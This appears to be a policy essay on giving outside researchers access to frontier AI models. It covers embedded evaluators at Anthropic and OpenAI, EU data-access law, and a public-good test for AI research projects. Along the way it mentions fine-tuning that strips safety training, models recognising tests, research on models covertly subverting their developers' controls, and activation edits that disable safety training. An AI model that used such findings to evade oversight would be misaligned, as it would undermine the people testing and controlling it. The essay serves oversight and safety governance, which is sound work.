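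Measuring what a model can do often requires fine-tuning, which means training it further. A model may refuse a question about viruses, or answer it badly because its training included few such questions, so testing it without fine-tuning may greatly underestimate what it could do. Fine-tuning it on some examples of the task gives a better estimate of what a determined customer, or a thief with a copy of the model, could get it to do.

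Researchers also train models further to see whether the safety training lasts. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with most of the harmful requests they tried. They used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to ordinary customers, so this kind of project does not always require the weights. Researchers who use such a service still depend on the developer to allow the experiment, and a developer that screens training examples for harmful content would block it.

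A newer reason for wanting deeper access is that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave once deployed. Activations might show that the model has recognised a test even when its answers do not.

### Three levels of access

Outside researchers can have one of three levels of access to a model. With chat or API access, they send text and receive text. With deeper access on the developer's own systems, they can also do some of what the developer's staff do, such as reading activations or running extra training, while the weights stay on those systems. At the third level, they have a copy of the weights.

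| Project | Chat or API | Deeper access on the developer's systems | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bad answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading and changing activations | No | If the developer provides the tools | Yes |
| Further training to measure ability | Only through a fine-tuning service, within its rules | If the developer permits it | Yes |
| Testing whether safety training lasts | Sometimes, as Qi and colleagues did | If the developer permits it | Yes |
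| Repeating a test years later | Only while the developer keeps the model running | The same | Yes |

The middle level of access closely resembles a secure environment for government data. It also lets the developer withdraw access by closing an account, which takes seconds. Once a researcher has a copy of the weights, the developer has no reliable way to get it back.

Toby Shevlane made the general case for controlled access in *Structured access* (2022). A developer could run a model on its own computers and limit what people did with it, instead of either publishing the model or hiding it. This arrangement suited customers better than researchers. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, 2023) found that existing interfaces were too limited for some of outside researchers' work, and suggested that developers build a special research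 API. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, fine-tune it and read about how its developer built it. They thought technical, physical and legal safeguards could keep the risk of leaks manageable.

By 2026 the debate had shifted from the model to the company developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, points out that a model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, and that the danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model.

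Some claims about a model's safety cannot be checked with the weights alone. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that someone would detect reasoning about it. Somebody with the weights could run the tests, but would need the company's logs to check the claim about internal use and its training records to check the one about training. An auditor may therefore need extensive access without holding the weights, while an interpretability researcher may need the model's activations but no company records.

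### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 several leading developers promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to describe such an arrangement in operation. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work.

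Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

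This was an improvement on the earlier terms. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), considers how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than a list of categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state whether they depended on redacted material, and include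 a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the cuts, because details of how to speed up AI research could be valuable to a competitor and perhaps dangerous if misused. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the best evidence for them. Output checkers in a British secure environment also remove material, but they do it to protect the people and firms in the data, whereas Anthropic is cutting material from an assessment of itself.

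Nothing in the announcement suggests that METR may take a copy of the weights outside the company. Employee-like access could let the team run experiments on the weights inside the company, but it might not, since many of a developer's employees presumably can't do that.

Anthropic's stated criteria are that evaluators should have expertise in assessing advanced models and be independent, for instance by holding no equity in the company. These are sensible conditions for choosing an evaluator, but in British terms they concern "safe people" and would not help anyone decide between two research projects. Before the METR arrangement, Anthropic had also given an outside safety researcher employee-level access to help with research rather than to check on the company, so it can accommodate projects of that kind when it wants to.

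### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a defined subject and gets access suited to that subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and staff who can explain them |
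| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training through interpretability | The internal workings of models, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints to sample from, and records of training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

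The checkpoints in the table are versions of a model's weights saved at some point in training, but OpenAI probably doesn't hand them over. METR can sample from a checkpoint, which means running it and collecting its answers, without holding a copy. Goodfire must get deeper access, because it could not analyse a model's internal workings from answers alone. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* do not mention weights.

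OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

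Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI's narrower approach limits what one careless or dishonest visitor could leak, and it resembles the British rule that researchers may request no more data than their project requires. An economist can list the variables they need before starting, but this is often impossible for someone looking for failures that the company has missed. Under Transluce's terms, its staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI declines, Transluce can take the disagreement to executives and then to the safety committee.

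Transluce also plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If it does, readers will learn more about refusals from this six-week pilot than from the whole British register. Apollo Research has a similar right under an agreement that gives six of its staff four months inside the company. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of that agreement.

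### How developers choose

Both developers started with organisations they already knew. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on training meant to stop models from scheming. In early 2026 METR had also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

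Picking familiar partners is reasonable for a first attempt, since they have relevant skills and have already handled secrets. But it gives an unknown researcher with a better idea very little guidance. Developers have published principles for how outside assessments should work, but none seems to have published criteria that a stranger could use to judge whether a project would qualify. They also don't list the proposals they turned down.

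Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could pay for a lot of evaluation, but Accenture's business makes its independence less obvious than that of a nonprofit that takes no fee. Transluce, for example, is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

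Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence. For now, a developer combines roles that the British system at least partly separates. The developer owns the material, judges the project, edits the results and, in OpenAI's case, approves the visiting staff. It is usually also the subject of the research, which HMRC seldom is when it shares earnings records.

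This gives developers a motive to prefer friendly or harmless projects, though the record so far does not prove that they do. METR and Apollo both look for serious failures, so a company that wanted only favourable findings would not have chosen them. Developers could have a subtler bias towards projects that are useful to them. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. A developer has less reason to spend staff time on an interpretability project that would mainly benefit its competitors or science in general, although a public-good test would count those benefits in full.

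### Government institutes and open applications

Government testers have had early access to private models for some time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK AI safety institutes, as both were first called, and with independent laboratories. It gave outside assessors access to early checkpoints of o3 and to the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outsiders have tested early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that independent laboratories use their own methods. Neither account mentions giving anyone a copy of the weights.

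Government access to a model does not necessarily mean thorough testing. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer criticised government evaluations in an article titled *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill is in much the same position as a British researcher asking a data owner for access.

European law gives officials stronger powers of access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must state the purpose and reasons for each request, and it can fine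 a developer that refuses. This gives regulators a published, enforceable ground for access, but a university team could not use it to obtain activations for its own study.

In 2025, researchers without such connections could apply directly to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program or to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which was aimed at safety and alignment research. Both offered credit towards API use. This helps a doctoral student who wants to send a model 100,000 questions and cannot afford it, but the student still sees only the answers. The openly advertised schemes therefore gave the shallowest level of access, while organisations that negotiated privately got deeper access.

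### What open-weight models already allow

Anyone without access to a developer's private weights can download an open-weight model instead. They can inspect its activations, train it further, remove its safety training and keep the copy indefinitely. They may have to accept a licence, but nobody asks whether their project serves the public.

The best of these models are not far behind the leading ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind them, Transformer reported.

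Most interpretability research needs no one's permission. A team with a new way to detect deception from activations can try it on V4 and publish the method and the exact version of the model, so other teams can repeat the work. Replication is much harder with closed models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights, EconoTimes reported.

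Cost is a bigger obstacle than permission for many academics. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least 13 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing any space for the calculations, and full retraining needs several times as much memory. Shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds, can help. It runs large open-weight models and lets researchers inspect and alter their activations remotely, which gives them the middle level of access without needing a developer's approval.

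Open models are a poorer substitute when the question is about a particular closed model. Two models with similar benchmark scores may have been trained very differently, so a deception detector that works on V4 might miss deception in Claude. Research methods carry over to closed models more easily than findings do. Researchers can't use an open model to learn whether Anthropic's safety training survives fine-tuning, or whether OpenAI's monitors would catch a model that misbehaved. Developers also have unreleased internal models, which METR, Apollo and Transluce negotiated to examine. A researcher who needs one of these models has no downloadable substitute.

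## Rewriting the public-good test for AI projects

With a published test, an unknown researcher would know what a project must offer before a developer should give it access to a private model. Nobody appears to have written such a test with a list of acceptable purposes like Britain's, but several authors have worked on parts of the problem.

### What others have proposed

GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, called for deeper access for outside researchers and a broader framework to govern it. *Beyond Release* (2025) cites the Five Safes, a framework used in data research, as an existing way to manage researchers' access. It also identifies two difficulties. Somebody has to vet applicants well enough to pick the right ones, and a developer that favours a few priority fields may miss useful work that nobody foresaw.

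Other proposals are mainly about people and security, or "safe people" and "safe settings" in the language of the Five Safes. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that platforms hosting these tools use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for users to show that they are legitimate. For general-purpose models, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches six types of access with the security risks each creates. The paper drew on consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. It recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a set time.

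Some access schemes publish their conditions but offer much less than model weights. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes for academics, including several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine stated who could apply. Successful applicants mostly received credits, accounts or computing time.

None of these sources seems to contain a test of a project's purpose that assessors could use as it stands. The four applications and the revised wording below are therefore invented, and no official body has endorsed the verdicts.

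### Four applications under the British wording

Suppose four applicants want access to a developer's newest private model, and a panel has to judge them by the six purposes in the Criteria as written.

A university team has found a pattern of activations in an open-weight model that appears when the model outputs a statement it internally represents as false. The team wants to know whether the private model has the same pattern. The obvious purpose to cite under the Criteria is extending understanding, but the Criteria limit this to understanding of "social or economic trends or events", which excludes a pattern inside a neural network.

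The team could claim to provide evidence for policy, since a government might one day require developers to monitor their models for deception. They could also argue that their findings would inform the developer's decision about whether to release the model, because the Criteria do not specify who has to be making a decision. A sympathetic panel would probably accept one of these arguments, but the team would have passed by presenting basic science as something else. A less sympathetic panel could refuse them and still be reading the Criteria correctly.

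Another weakness of the argument about the developer's decision is that the decision must be likely to significantly benefit the UK or people connected with it, who make up about 1% of the world's population. A way to detect deception would help them along with everyone else, so the team could meet the condition, but the panel would be ignoring almost all of the benefit.

The replication group's case is much easier. The developer has announced that extra training cut the rate at which its model hides mistakes from users to 1%, and the group wants to repeat the developer's test with new examples. Replicating, validating or challenging existing research is an accepted purpose, so the group passes whether it expects to confirm the result or overturn it. The only possible objection is that developers often announce safety results in documents that accompany a product, which a strict reader might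 not call research.

A start-up is building a test of whether AI models help people commit fraud, which it plans to sell to banks. It wants to try the private model before release so that its product is ready on launch day. The Criteria do not exclude companies, and better information about fraud could support policy, so a skilfully written application might pass. But the start-up's primary purpose is to get a product to market ahead of competitors. It should fail for the same reason as the maker of self-service tills that wanted a study of minimum wages.

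Finally, a doctoral student wants to explore the model's internal workings but has no research question yet, and so cannot name a purpose. A lot of good research begins this way. The nearest British equivalent would be an exploratory project, but even those are meant to establish whether a particular study is feasible.

The British wording therefore works best for applicants who want to check a claim or inform a government, and worst for basic interpretability research, which is one of the main reasons anyone needs access to a model's internals.

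### A list of purposes for AI

The fault is easy to fix because the British list is well structured. Each purpose can keep its function, with AI models replacing statistics as its subject.

| Purpose in the Criteria | Possible version for AI projects |
|---|---|
| Evidence for public policy decisions | Evidence for decisions by governments, regulators or courts about AI |
| Evidence for delivering public services | Evidence for deciding whether and how public services should use AI |
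| Evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefit to the UK or people connected with it | Evidence for decisions, including a developer's, that are likely to reduce harm from AI significantly in any country |
| Replicating, validating, challenging or reviewing research, including official statistics | Replicating, validating, challenging or reviewing claims about a model's abilities, behaviour or safety, wherever the developer made them |
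| Significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends or events | Significantly extending understanding of how AI models work, how they behave or how they affect society |
| Improving the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research, including official statistics | Creating or improving ways to test, monitor or control AI models, if other people can check and use them |

The deception team now passes because learning whether two models share an internal pattern extends understanding of how models work. If the pattern proves reliable, it could also become a way to monitor them. The team would still have to explain what result would count against its idea. A detector that flags 95% of false statements is nearly useless if it also flags half of the true ones.

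The replication group still passes under the new wording. The new wording also removes the quibble about what counts as research, so a developer could not prevent a claim from being examined by making it in a blog post.

The start-up's case becomes harder to decide under the revised purpose. It is improving a way to test models, and banks benefit from knowing which models help fraudsters. But the purpose also requires that other people can check and use the method, and the start-up can reasonably object that if it publishes every question, developers can train their models on them and the results will no longer be meaningful.

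A reasonable compromise would let the start-up publish the method, a sample of questions and all the results, and give the complete test to an independent body that could check it. This resembles the exception in the *Digital Economy Act 2017* draft for details whose publication would damage a project's contribution to the public interest. If the start-up refused, its main purpose would probably be the sale. The panel could also approve the research without granting a head start, by giving the same early access to any competitor that met the conditions.

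The student still fails the rewritten test, and should, because if the list of purposes included "seeing what turns up", every application would pass. The student needs an easy way to find a question, and open-weight models already provide one.

The purpose about understanding is the weak point of the revised list, because almost any competent study of an AI model extends understanding of how it works, including a study that mainly helps companies train more powerful models. Adding the words "for safety" would not help much, since applicants would learn to include them. A narrower version could require the team to show which failures its work would help to predict or prevent, but teams doing early-stage interpretability research often could not show this.

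It seems better to leave the purpose broad and rely on other conditions, as the British system does. A separate check would have to deal with findings or methods that could cause harm. The necessity condition would also exclude many projects.

### Whether less access would do

British applicants must already show that published data would not be enough. Applicants for AI model access would similarly have to show that they could not use an open-weight model, or a private model with less access than they want.

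A project's access depends on more than whether it gets a chat window or the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for the evaluation. The replication group, for example, may need only ordinary answers from the model, but it also needs the developer's original instructions and scoring rules, and enough weeks to use them. Giving it the activations would not make up for missing scoring rules.

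| Applicant | Least access that would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deception team | Reading activations remotely on the developer's systems | A chat window shows only answers, and an open-weight model cannot reveal what is inside this one |
| Replication group | API access to the version in the announcement, plus the original scoring rules | A later version might behave differently |
| Start-up | API access | The product scores a model's answers |
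| Student | An open-weight model | Nothing in the plan depends on a private model yet |

So none of the four projects needs a copy of the weights. This is partly because of how the cases were chosen, but most other projects probably won't need one either once a developer can let outsiders read activations and run extra training on the developer's own systems.

The exceptions would be projects that cannot rely on the developer's systems. An investigator might suspect that the developer gives testers a better-behaved model than it gives customers, or a team might want to repeat an experiment in ten years, when the company may have closed. An independent secure environment could hold a copy of the weights for them. That would add another place where the weights could be stolen, so it should require a strong case.

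Applicants must also justify the amount of access they request. If the hidden-mistake rate is really 3% rather than the announced 1%, the replication group would expect about three failures in 100 tests instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 tests it would expect about 30 instead of ten, which is hard to attribute to chance. A request for 1,000 tests is therefore proportionate, while a request for 100,000 would need another purpose, such as comparing many kinds of mistake.

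Necessity can be difficult to prove. The deception team cannot show that the private model differs from an open one without first looking inside the private model. A fair panel would accept results from an open-weight model and a plausible reason why the private one might differ, such as a different method of safety training. If the team had not tried its idea on an open model, the panel could ask it to do that first.

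A developer could also misuse the condition by telling every critic to study another developer's model. To prevent this, the condition should be applied according to the claim under investigation, since nobody can check one company's safety training on another company's model.

### Choosing between projects that pass

The British test sets a threshold for projects to meet but doesn't rank them. This suits shared data better than AI models, because each experiment on a large model uses expensive chips, and deep access can require help from engineers who understand the developer's systems.

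Suppose a developer can spare 12 weeks of one engineer's time this quarter, and eight approved projects need four weeks each. Only three can go ahead, and the threshold does not help anyone choose which.

The simplest method is to serve whoever applied first, but this rewards those who heard about the scheme early, who will mostly be people the developer already knows. A lottery is fairer and almost free to run, but it gives an excellent project the same chance as a barely acceptable one. Ranking uses more information and lets assessors consider the time each project needs. A ninth project that needed all 12 weeks ought to be worth more than the three smaller ones it would displace.

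Ranking could push out replications, though, and ranking by priority subject would risk missing contributions that nobody foresees, a problem *Beyond Release* warns about. A mixed system could reserve one place in three for replication, rank the remaining projects roughly, and draw lots between those that assessors cannot choose between.

Who ranks the projects matters more than which method they use. If an independent panel approved eight projects and the developer then picked three, the developer would regain most of the control the panel was meant to remove. It could choose three harmless projects every quarter without ever refusing a critical one. The developer should report how much time and computing it has, and the panel should decide how to use them.

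The panel would also have to make sure researchers use the places they get. Lavinda describes leading a scientific team at an American university that had won a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required a review even for free AI tools, so Lavinda requested one. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automated ticket. One case cannot show how common this problem is, and seven of the ten programmes in the study reported no measure of use or results, so their operators may not know either.

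A delay like that wastes little when the award is an account, but it could deprive another team of a place when the award is an engineer's time. Requiring a university's approval before the award would prevent this but would favour rich universities with plenty of administrators. It would be less unfair to hold a place for a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, and then offer it to the next team.

### Europe's test for platform data

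The European Union has already tried taking decisions about research access away from the companies that hold the data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

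- be affiliated with a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU, or measures to reduce them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Systemic risks are broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and fundamental rights. Studying these risks is a much narrower purpose than the six British purposes, and the exclusion of commercial interests is stricter than anything in the Criteria. Before applying, researchers must also consider whether public data would meet their needs, which is the same idea as trying an open-weight model first.

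Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives an initial assessment, or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. The regulator in the platform's country makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must comply with. The *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, repeats this duty in Irish law.

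Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the company can ask the regulator to amend a request only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must then propose another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the regulator decides.

The early results are poor. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The application was refused on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) explains that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team could not even prove that they worked for universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

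The team failed the conditions on affiliation, commercial independence, security, the need for the data and the plan for publication. The purpose of the research is not among the listed failures. That condition most resembles the public-good test, and it was apparently one of the two the team passed.

Other applicants had little more success. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access by then. Regulators had still approved nobody in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

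| | Digital Economy Act | Article 40, non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted purposes | Six broad ones | Systemic risks in the EU and measures against them |
| Companies as applicants | Allowed | Excluded by the conditions on affiliation and commercial interests |
| Who judges the project | The Authority and its Panel | The regulator in the platform's country |
| Can the data holder refuse? | Yes | No, but it can seek changes on limited grounds |
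| Results in roughly the first year | Nearly 100 projects accredited | No approvals in the first ten months |

The comparison makes Britain look slightly better than it should. The Authority had run an older scheme for years, and most of its early projects used data from its own executive office, whereas the European regulators were starting from nothing against companies that had opposed the law. Still, Britain combines an easy test with an owner's right to refuse, while the EU has a harder test and no such veto. Removing the veto gave researchers a stronger formal right, but it also turned each application into a legal case that a company might challenge in court, and regulators have examined the paperwork with that in mind.

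Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of this burden because the data are so sensitive. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also point out that regulators are short of resources, so careless applications delay everyone else. A test for AI models would have the same problem if it required a two-person research group to produce as much paperwork as a bank.

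Article 40 would suit only some of the four AI applicants. The replication group might qualify if the developer's extra training counted as a measure against a systemic risk. The deception team would have to connect its pattern of activations to a risk in the EU, so it would probably have to describe basic science as policy research again. The start-up would fail because of its commercial interests, and the student would have nothing to put under purpose or necessity.

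The law may soon apply to an AI developer in practice. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply. Researchers could then seek the company's internal data on how people use ChatGPT or how it affects elections.

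It is far less certain that researchers could obtain activations or weights. Someone would have to establish that these count as data about a systemic risk, and OpenAI could reply that sharing them would expose trade secrets and weaken its security. That objection would be strong for weights but weaker for a limited set of activations that researchers read on OpenAI's own computers, and the company would have to suggest an alternative.

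### Whether developers should keep a veto

A British data owner can refuse an accredited project, and a developer that voluntarily adopted the same system would presumably keep that right. This would be much more dangerous than letting a data owner refuse, because the developer might turn away a group trying to replicate its announced results in order to protect them.

Letting a developer judge proposals could discourage critical research before anyone applies. Regulators have found only weak signs that British researchers avoid challenging data owners, but an AI researcher has more to lose. The company that judges the proposal may also supply the researcher's computing credits, control access to the next model and be a likely future employer. Someone in that position might propose a study of how models represent grammar instead of one that looks for hidden mistakes. The developer could then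 approve every application it received and still avoid scrutiny.

Developers nevertheless have good arguments for keeping the final say, the most serious of which is security. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. An academic panel that approved a project would not have to deal with the consequences of a theft.

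Developers can also argue that the British comparison is unfair. The government collects earnings records under legal compulsion, partly at the public's expense, so the public has some claim to benefit from them, whereas a company's investors paid for its model. The company's engineers also know its systems better than any panel would, and can recognise when an innocent-looking request would reveal how it trains its models.

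Most of these arguments, though, are about how researchers work, not which questions they ask. If reading activations on the developer's computers is safe enough for a study of grammar, it is usually safe enough for a study of deception. A developer with a genuine security concern can ask for tighter controls on both studies. It would need a specific reason to accept the grammar study but refuse the more critical one.

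Platforms have used the security argument selectively before. Bruns reports that they opposed Article 40 by arguing that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, although they regularly sold the same data to paying customers. An AI developer that sells fine-tuning to the public would be similarly selective if it told safety researchers that fine-tuning was too risky to offer them.

There is also some evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves. Under a separate route in Article 40, researchers apply to the platforms for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. X rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to figures Bruns reports from another talk. The two companies may have received different kinds of application, but a gap that large suggests the result depends heavily on who is judging.

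Researchers on that route can at least go to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to X's public data, without quotas, for research on risks before the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). If a developer refuses an AI researcher access today, the researcher generally has no comparable right to enforce.

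The argument that a model is its developer's property is harder to answer. Governments inspect privately owned factories and aircraft, so private ownership alone does not rule out outside access. But those inspections take place under laws that define what inspectors may see, and a voluntary panel has no such authority. It could bind a developer only through a contract, which the developer might decline to renew after an embarrassing finding.

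The best compromise is probably to give a developer an absolute veto only over copies of its weights leaving its systems, because a mistake there is permanent and few projects need a copy. For research done on its own systems, the developer could object on grounds of security, confidentiality or workload, but it would have to offer an alternative, and an independent panel would decide. This is close to the European procedure. The developer could charge for the cost of the work, as British public authorities may.

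The order of decisions would also have to change. In Britain the owner usually decides first, but an AI panel should receive the application first and send it to the developer only after approving its purpose. If the developer then refused, the panel could publish the refusal with the developer's reasons, leaving out anything that would help a thief or a competitor.

Some developers would refuse to join on these terms, and forcing them might not achieve much by itself. A company can obey an order for access and still provide slow tools, poor documentation and an engineer who is rarely available. According to Bruns, the catalogues that platforms must publish under the European law to show researchers which data they can request are still "highly superficial". Deep access to a model depends even more on the developer's help, so a panel with the power to overrule a company would still need to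 keep most of that company's cooperation.

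## Research that could do harm as well as good

A panel ought to refuse some projects that would meet the revised purposes. A team could sincerely want to extend understanding of how AI models work and still discover something that helps people misuse them. The British Criteria have no rule for weighing such harm, so a panel for AI projects would need a separate harm test and have to apply it before anyone knew the results.

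### Why statistics can manage without a harm test

The main risk of government data is that somebody will identify a person or a firm. Britain's other controls work well against this risk because researchers seldom need the identifying details. The minimum-wage economists, for example, do not need firms' names to find out whether those with many low-paid workers bought more machines. A processor can therefore remove most of the risk by removing such details, while keeping most of the data's value.

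Output checkers also know what to look for. If a table gives the total investment of two firms, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Checkers can prevent this, without understanding the economics, by requiring a minimum number of firms behind every figure. Under the UK Statistics Authority's March 2018 text of the code, these checks were meant to reduce the risk of "other misuse of the data" as well as identification, but the text did not explain what else checkers should stop.

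Accurate statistics can do harm, as the public dialogue's example of knife crime showed. But such harm is usually indirect and hard to predict, and a panel that refused projects because of it would block a lot of useful research.

### Why the same controls protect less with AI

A data provider can delete names from a dataset before sharing it, but a model's dangerous capabilities are often exactly what researchers need to study. A developer could train the model to refuse questions about viruses, or try to remove what it has learned about them. A team that wanted to know how dangerous the original was would then be testing a different model.

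A secure environment would still help, because it would make the weights harder to steal, but it couldn't stop researchers from remembering what they discovered. For example, a team might find that a small change to a model's activations switches off its safety training. The finding could be correct, useful to the developer and harmless to anyone's privacy, but it could also show people how to do the same to an open-weight model. An output checker who looked only for personal information would release it.

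The British duty to publish would then make matters worse, because the harm may begin with publication. The 2026 draft's exception might let the team leave out the details, but it would not help a panel decide whether the team should do the work at all.

### An evaluation of dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose a university team wants to measure how much an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The team asks for a version that doesn't refuse questions about making pathogens, and for permission to train it further. The purpose is good, because the results could persuade the developer to delay the release or add safeguards.

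Before the project starts, the panel can check the team's experience, read the test questions and find out how much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but it can't know how the model will perform. Evidence that the model performs poorly would be reassuring and fairly safe to publish. If the model does well, the developer would learn of the risk, but malicious people would also learn which model to use or steal, and the model's answers might themselves be dangerous.

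Researchers already have to make this kind of judgement about their own work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduced a test of AI agents on biological tasks and found that models matched or beat experts on some. The researchers acknowledged that publishing the test could draw attention to dangerous abilities. They withheld the prompt for a task about evading screening, used tasks that tested publicly documented capabilities, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the remaining risks. These precautions are sensible, but a panel would add the judgement of people who did not stand to benefit from publication.

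The panel should compare the project with what would happen without it. If customers could get the same answers after release, the evaluation would add little danger and might prevent a lot. The further training is more worrying because it could produce a version of the model more dangerous than any before it. The panel could require the team to keep that version on the developer's systems, log every question, and delete the version at the end. The team could publish its overall scores and general method, and give the detailed answers only to the developer and a government institute.

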